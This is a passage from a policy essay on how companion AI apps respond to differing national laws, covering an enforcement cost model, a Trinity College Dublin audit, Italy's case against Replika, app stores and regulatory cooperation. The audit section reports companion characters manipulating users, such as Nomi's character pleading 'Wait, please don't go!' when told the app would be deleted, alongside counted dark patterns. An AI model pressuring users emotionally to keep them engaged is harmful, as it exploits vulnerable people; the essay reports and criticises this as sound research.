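Here p is the chance of enforcement in a given year, R the revenue the company loses if it must leave the market, F the fine, C the cost of compliance, and L the revenue lost because the compliant product is less attractive.

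Suppose a companion app earns $2 million a year in a country. Complying with the rule costs $200,000 for age checks and staff, and the colder, safer version of the app earns $100,000 less, so C + L is $300,000. The fine is $30,000, roughly the maximum under China's Measures; the other figures are invented. Ignoring the rule stops being more profitable than complying when p reaches 300,000 ÷ 2,030,000, or about 15%.

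| Choice | Expected annual revenue after these costs |
| --- | --- |
| Comply | $1,700,000 |
| Ignore the rule, 5% chance of enforcement | $1,898,500 |
| Ignore the rule, 15% chance | $1,695,500 |
| Ignore the rule, 30% chance | $1,391,000 |

Nearly all the deterrence comes from the threat of removal. The fine alone would not deter the company even if enforcement were certain, because the company would save $300,000 by ignoring the rule and lose at most $30,000.

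A larger fine changes this. According to Asia Times, New York's first companion law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or almost $5.5 million over a year. At that level, ignoring the rule would stop being profitable at about 4%. But a fine only matters if the government can collect it. Several European privacy regulators have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros. Clearview has resisted paying and had little business in Europe to lose, so both R and F were close to zero in practice.

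Governments that start with a warning or a grace period, as China and South Korea do, weaken the threat further. A company that expects a warning can ignore the rule until the warning arrives, then comply without penalty. Warnings are still reasonable while a rule is new and vague, since a company may not know what the rule requires.

The real value of p is probably low for most companion apps. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) identifies only two cases in which a regulator pursued a companion app under EU data protection law, both in Italy, while at least 337 companion apps were active by July 2025. Not all of those apps serve Europeans, but the two targets, Replika and Character.AI, are among the best known. For an obscure app, the chance of a case in any one year is likely well under 1%.

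In a small market, complying can also cost more than the company earns there. If the same app earned only $200,000 in a country, it would still have to spend $200,000 on age checks and staff and would lose about $10,000 from the colder product. The company would then leave or ignore the rule, and ignoring it would be more profitable than leaving unless the chance of enforcement exceeded 87%. If ten such countries had the same rule, the company could spread the $200,000 over all of them, and complying would be more profitable than ignoring the rule once the chance of enforcement exceeded about 13%.

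The calculation leaves out several factors. Victims can sue a company, journalists can damage its reputation, and many managers obey laws because they are laws. Parents might also prefer the safer product, which would make L negative. Most importantly, p rises with success, because regulators notice popular apps first. A company might reasonably ignore a rule while it is small and comply once it is large, which would leave users of small apps the least protected.

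### Five apps examined in Dublin

The best evidence on how companion apps treat foreign law comes from a Trinity College Dublin audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues started with more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customize their characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher recorded the same scripted session on each app, creating an account, exploring the free features and then buying a subscription. At least two colleagues independently marked up each recording.

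Rauh and colleagues counted 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, such as characters claiming to have emotions or proposing to go out for coffee. When the researcher said they planned to delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship". The characters on Linky and Replika asked why. These were single messages, and Rauh and colleagues do not treat them as a systematic test.

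Of the five apps, Paradot (58) and Replika (51), both American, had the most instances of anthropomorphic design, while Linky (18), from Singapore, and HiWaifu (19), from Hong Kong, had the fewest. This result doesn't suggest that Asian companies specialize in humanlike design, though five apps are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers can count more instances in apps with more features.

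None of the five providers is based in Britain or the EU. European data protection law requires most foreign companies that regularly handle Europeans' data to appoint a representative in the EU, but according to the Lab only Replika has done so, in Germany. HiWaifu lists a British contact but does not make clear whether that contact is a legal representative. Replika's and Paradot's terms specify Californian law, Nomi's terms specify Maryland law, and Linky's privacy policy specifies the law of Singapore.

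Choice-of-law clauses have less legal effect than users might think. Under EU law, a company that directs its business at consumers in a member state can't use one to remove the mandatory protections of their home country. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that such a clause can be unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the foreign law applies. Rauh and colleagues consider the clauses incompatible with EU consumer rights. The main practical effect of the clauses may be to discourage complaints, since an Irish user who reads that Californian law governs the contract may give up.

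The audit doesn't show that the companies chose to be outside Europe to avoid its rules. Companies usually start where their founders live, and most popular apps of every kind come from outside Europe. California would also be an odd choice for a company avoiding regulation, given how strict its companion laws have become.

Even a company's location can be hard to establish. The Lab's brief places Nomi in the United States in one passage and apparently in Singapore in another.

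The missing representatives suggest indifference more than jurisdiction shopping. Agencies will act as a company's representative for a modest fee, so cost can hardly explain why four of the five companies don't have one. They may not know about the requirement, or may think nobody will enforce it.

Evidence of jurisdiction shopping could include a company moving shortly after a law passed, internal documents that mention the law as a reason, or an app that has safeguards in strict places but drops them elsewhere. Researchers could test for the last of these by running the Dublin script on the same apps in Los Angeles, Seoul and Tokyo.

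### Italy's action against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the San Francisco company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data because it was concerned about children and emotionally vulnerable people. The company had no establishment in the EU, so the authority could act without deferring to a regulator in another member state. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. According to AI Accountability Lab, the violations included failing to give users mandatory information and having no representative in the EU, and there were doubts about the legal basis for using people's data.

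The case shows that a foreign address doesn't protect a company that wants customers in the country. It also shows that fines can be slow. The emergency order to stop the service came two years before the fine, so it protected users much sooner.

In July 2026 the same authority published a preliminary decision against Character.AI over similar problems, and proceedings are continuing. The Lab overstates the evidence when it infers from this decision, and from the other apps' policies, that the action against Replika had no deterrent effect. The audit took place only about six months after the fine became public, and nobody knows what the other companies would have done without the fine. Replika, the company fined, was also the only one of the five with an EU representative.

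Privacy enforcement may have improved Replika's paperwork without making the app less manipulative. Rauh and colleagues counted 187 dark patterns in how the audited apps presented information and choices, and 50 of them were in Replika, more than in any other app.

### Chinese companion apps abroad

Several Chinese companies run companion apps for foreign users, and some have separate versions for China. MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, offers Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. Linky comes from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, but Singapore law governs the app's privacy policy.

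Separate apps make it easy to apply Chinese rules only in China. But MiniMax launched both of its apps in 2023, almost three years before the Measures took effect, so the Measures can't have caused the split. China's older rules on political content and on sending data abroad are more likely reasons, along with differences in language and payment systems. A base in Singapore may also reassure customers and investors who distrust Chinese companies.

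The Measures could still push companies further toward foreign markets, but it is too early to tell. Some of the features that large Chinese platforms withdrew may return, since *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026) describes them as suspended pending further review. If companies instead move staff and advertising abroad, or launch new characters only overseas, that would be the clearest case so far of jurisdiction shopping in companion AI.

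An exported app is still subject to the law of the user's country. Talkie, which is Chinese, must have a suicide protocol for its users in California, just as Replika must. Japanese law requires much less of such apps, whether they are Chinese or American.

### One strict version for everyone

Companies sometimes apply the strictest rule everywhere, which people call the Brussels effect because the strict rule is often European. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C charging ports on iPhones worldwide after the EU required them, since making two kinds of phone wasn't worth the trouble.

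Companion apps are much easier to vary by location. A company can check where a user is and turn on a two-hour reminder in China, or a break reminder for minors in California. Companies are therefore likely to apply the strictest rule to all users only when they can't easily tell users apart or fear lawsuits everywhere.

Character.AI comes closest to an example. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. California's law had not yet taken effect and didn't ban such conversations. Bereaved families were suing the company, and senators had just proposed a federal ban on companions for minors. Liability and bad publicity explain the decision better than any particular statute.

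Replika removed erotic role-play for users in general in February 2023, around the time of the Italian order. The timing suggests a link, but the company may have acted to protect its reputation or to comply with app store rules. It is hard to find a companion company that has clearly applied one country's rule worldwide because of that country's law.

### App stores and local representatives

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* warns that companies can operate from permissive countries and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. For a companion app, the main intermediary is usually an app store, which is also the easiest place to block the app. China already requires app stores to check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments. Rauh and colleagues want online marketplaces elsewhere to have a system to protect consumers from malpractice.

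Apple and Google run the main app stores outside China, so a regulator that can't find a developer in Hong Kong can still write to them. In the calculation above, a duty on the stores raises p for every app at once and makes the loss of R a credible threat.

South Korea's 2025 dispute with the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek shows the strength and the limits of this approach. After the privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores for about two months while it changed its privacy practices. But people who already had the app could keep it, and the website still worked. Many companion services, especially sexual ones, run mainly as websites, and a determined user can run an open model at home.

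Apple and Google earn commission on subscriptions, which gives them a reason to tolerate popular apps, and they might reject small developers to be safe. They should therefore check only things they can verify, such as whether a company has filed an assessment or named a representative, because they can't judge whether an app induces dependence. The EU already requires some checks of this kind. Its Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces collect traders' contact details, and in 2025 Apple removed apps from its European store if their developers had not said whether they were traders.

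A local representative gives regulators and users someone to write to, but EU data protection regulators don't generally hold the representative liable for the company's fines, so one without financial backing adds little to F. Requiring representatives is most useful if app stores refuse to list apps that don't have one. South Korea exempts smaller foreign companies from appointing an agent, which saves them money, but their apps are the kind that regulators would find hardest to trace.

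### Cooperation and a common minimum

Cooperation between regulators would help most with evidence. Italy has done nearly all the European enforcement against companion apps, though the same apps operate in other EU member states. The Lab has presented its findings to Ireland's data protection and media regulators, and knows of no consumer protection investigation into companion apps. EU consumer authorities already have a network for joint cases, which took action in 2025 over virtual currency in a children's horse game. All five apps in the Dublin audit also use virtual currencies, which can obscure how much people are spending.

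Wider cooperation will be harder. Li reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI, launched in Shanghai in July 2026. But regulators need to trust each other's courts and privacy laws before they share case files. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments see leadership in AI as vital to their security.

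That reasoning applies better to chips and training data than to companion AI. No country's security depends on whether a chatbot lets people say goodbye, and adapting such features to local rules costs relatively little. Consumer protection, which Lancieri and colleagues give as an example of local rules that coexist with fairly little conflict, is a closer match for companion AI. Americans and Europeans have different warranty rights but buy many of the same products.

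A common minimum would still help, because companies could spread the fixed cost of compliance over several countries. In the invented example, it made compliance worthwhile for ten small markets that the company would otherwise have left or served illegally. According to the law firm Han Kun, China, the United States and Europe are already converging on a requirement that companies disclose that a chatbot is an AI. Disclosure alone would be a poor minimum, since most users already know this. A better one would also require companies to refer suicidal users to help and let people leave promptly when they want to. Countries could then add their own rules on matters such as virtual partners for adults, and companies could handle most of these with a setting for each country.

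The minimum also has to let jurisdictions set stricter rules. A U.S. federal law that only set basic safeguards would leave New York's ban on flattering minors in place. Companies that want a single national rule have reason to prefer a law that overrides state companion laws, which could remove the ban.

Companies can also influence the rules without moving. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies used the international race in AI to persuade California's governor to veto a 2024 bill on AI safety, and European companies used it to make the EU's AI Act more favorable to them. A legislature that fears losing an industry may weaken a rule before any company moves. Under a destination rule, a companion AI company would usually gain little by leaving, so legislators should ask what it would save by doing so.
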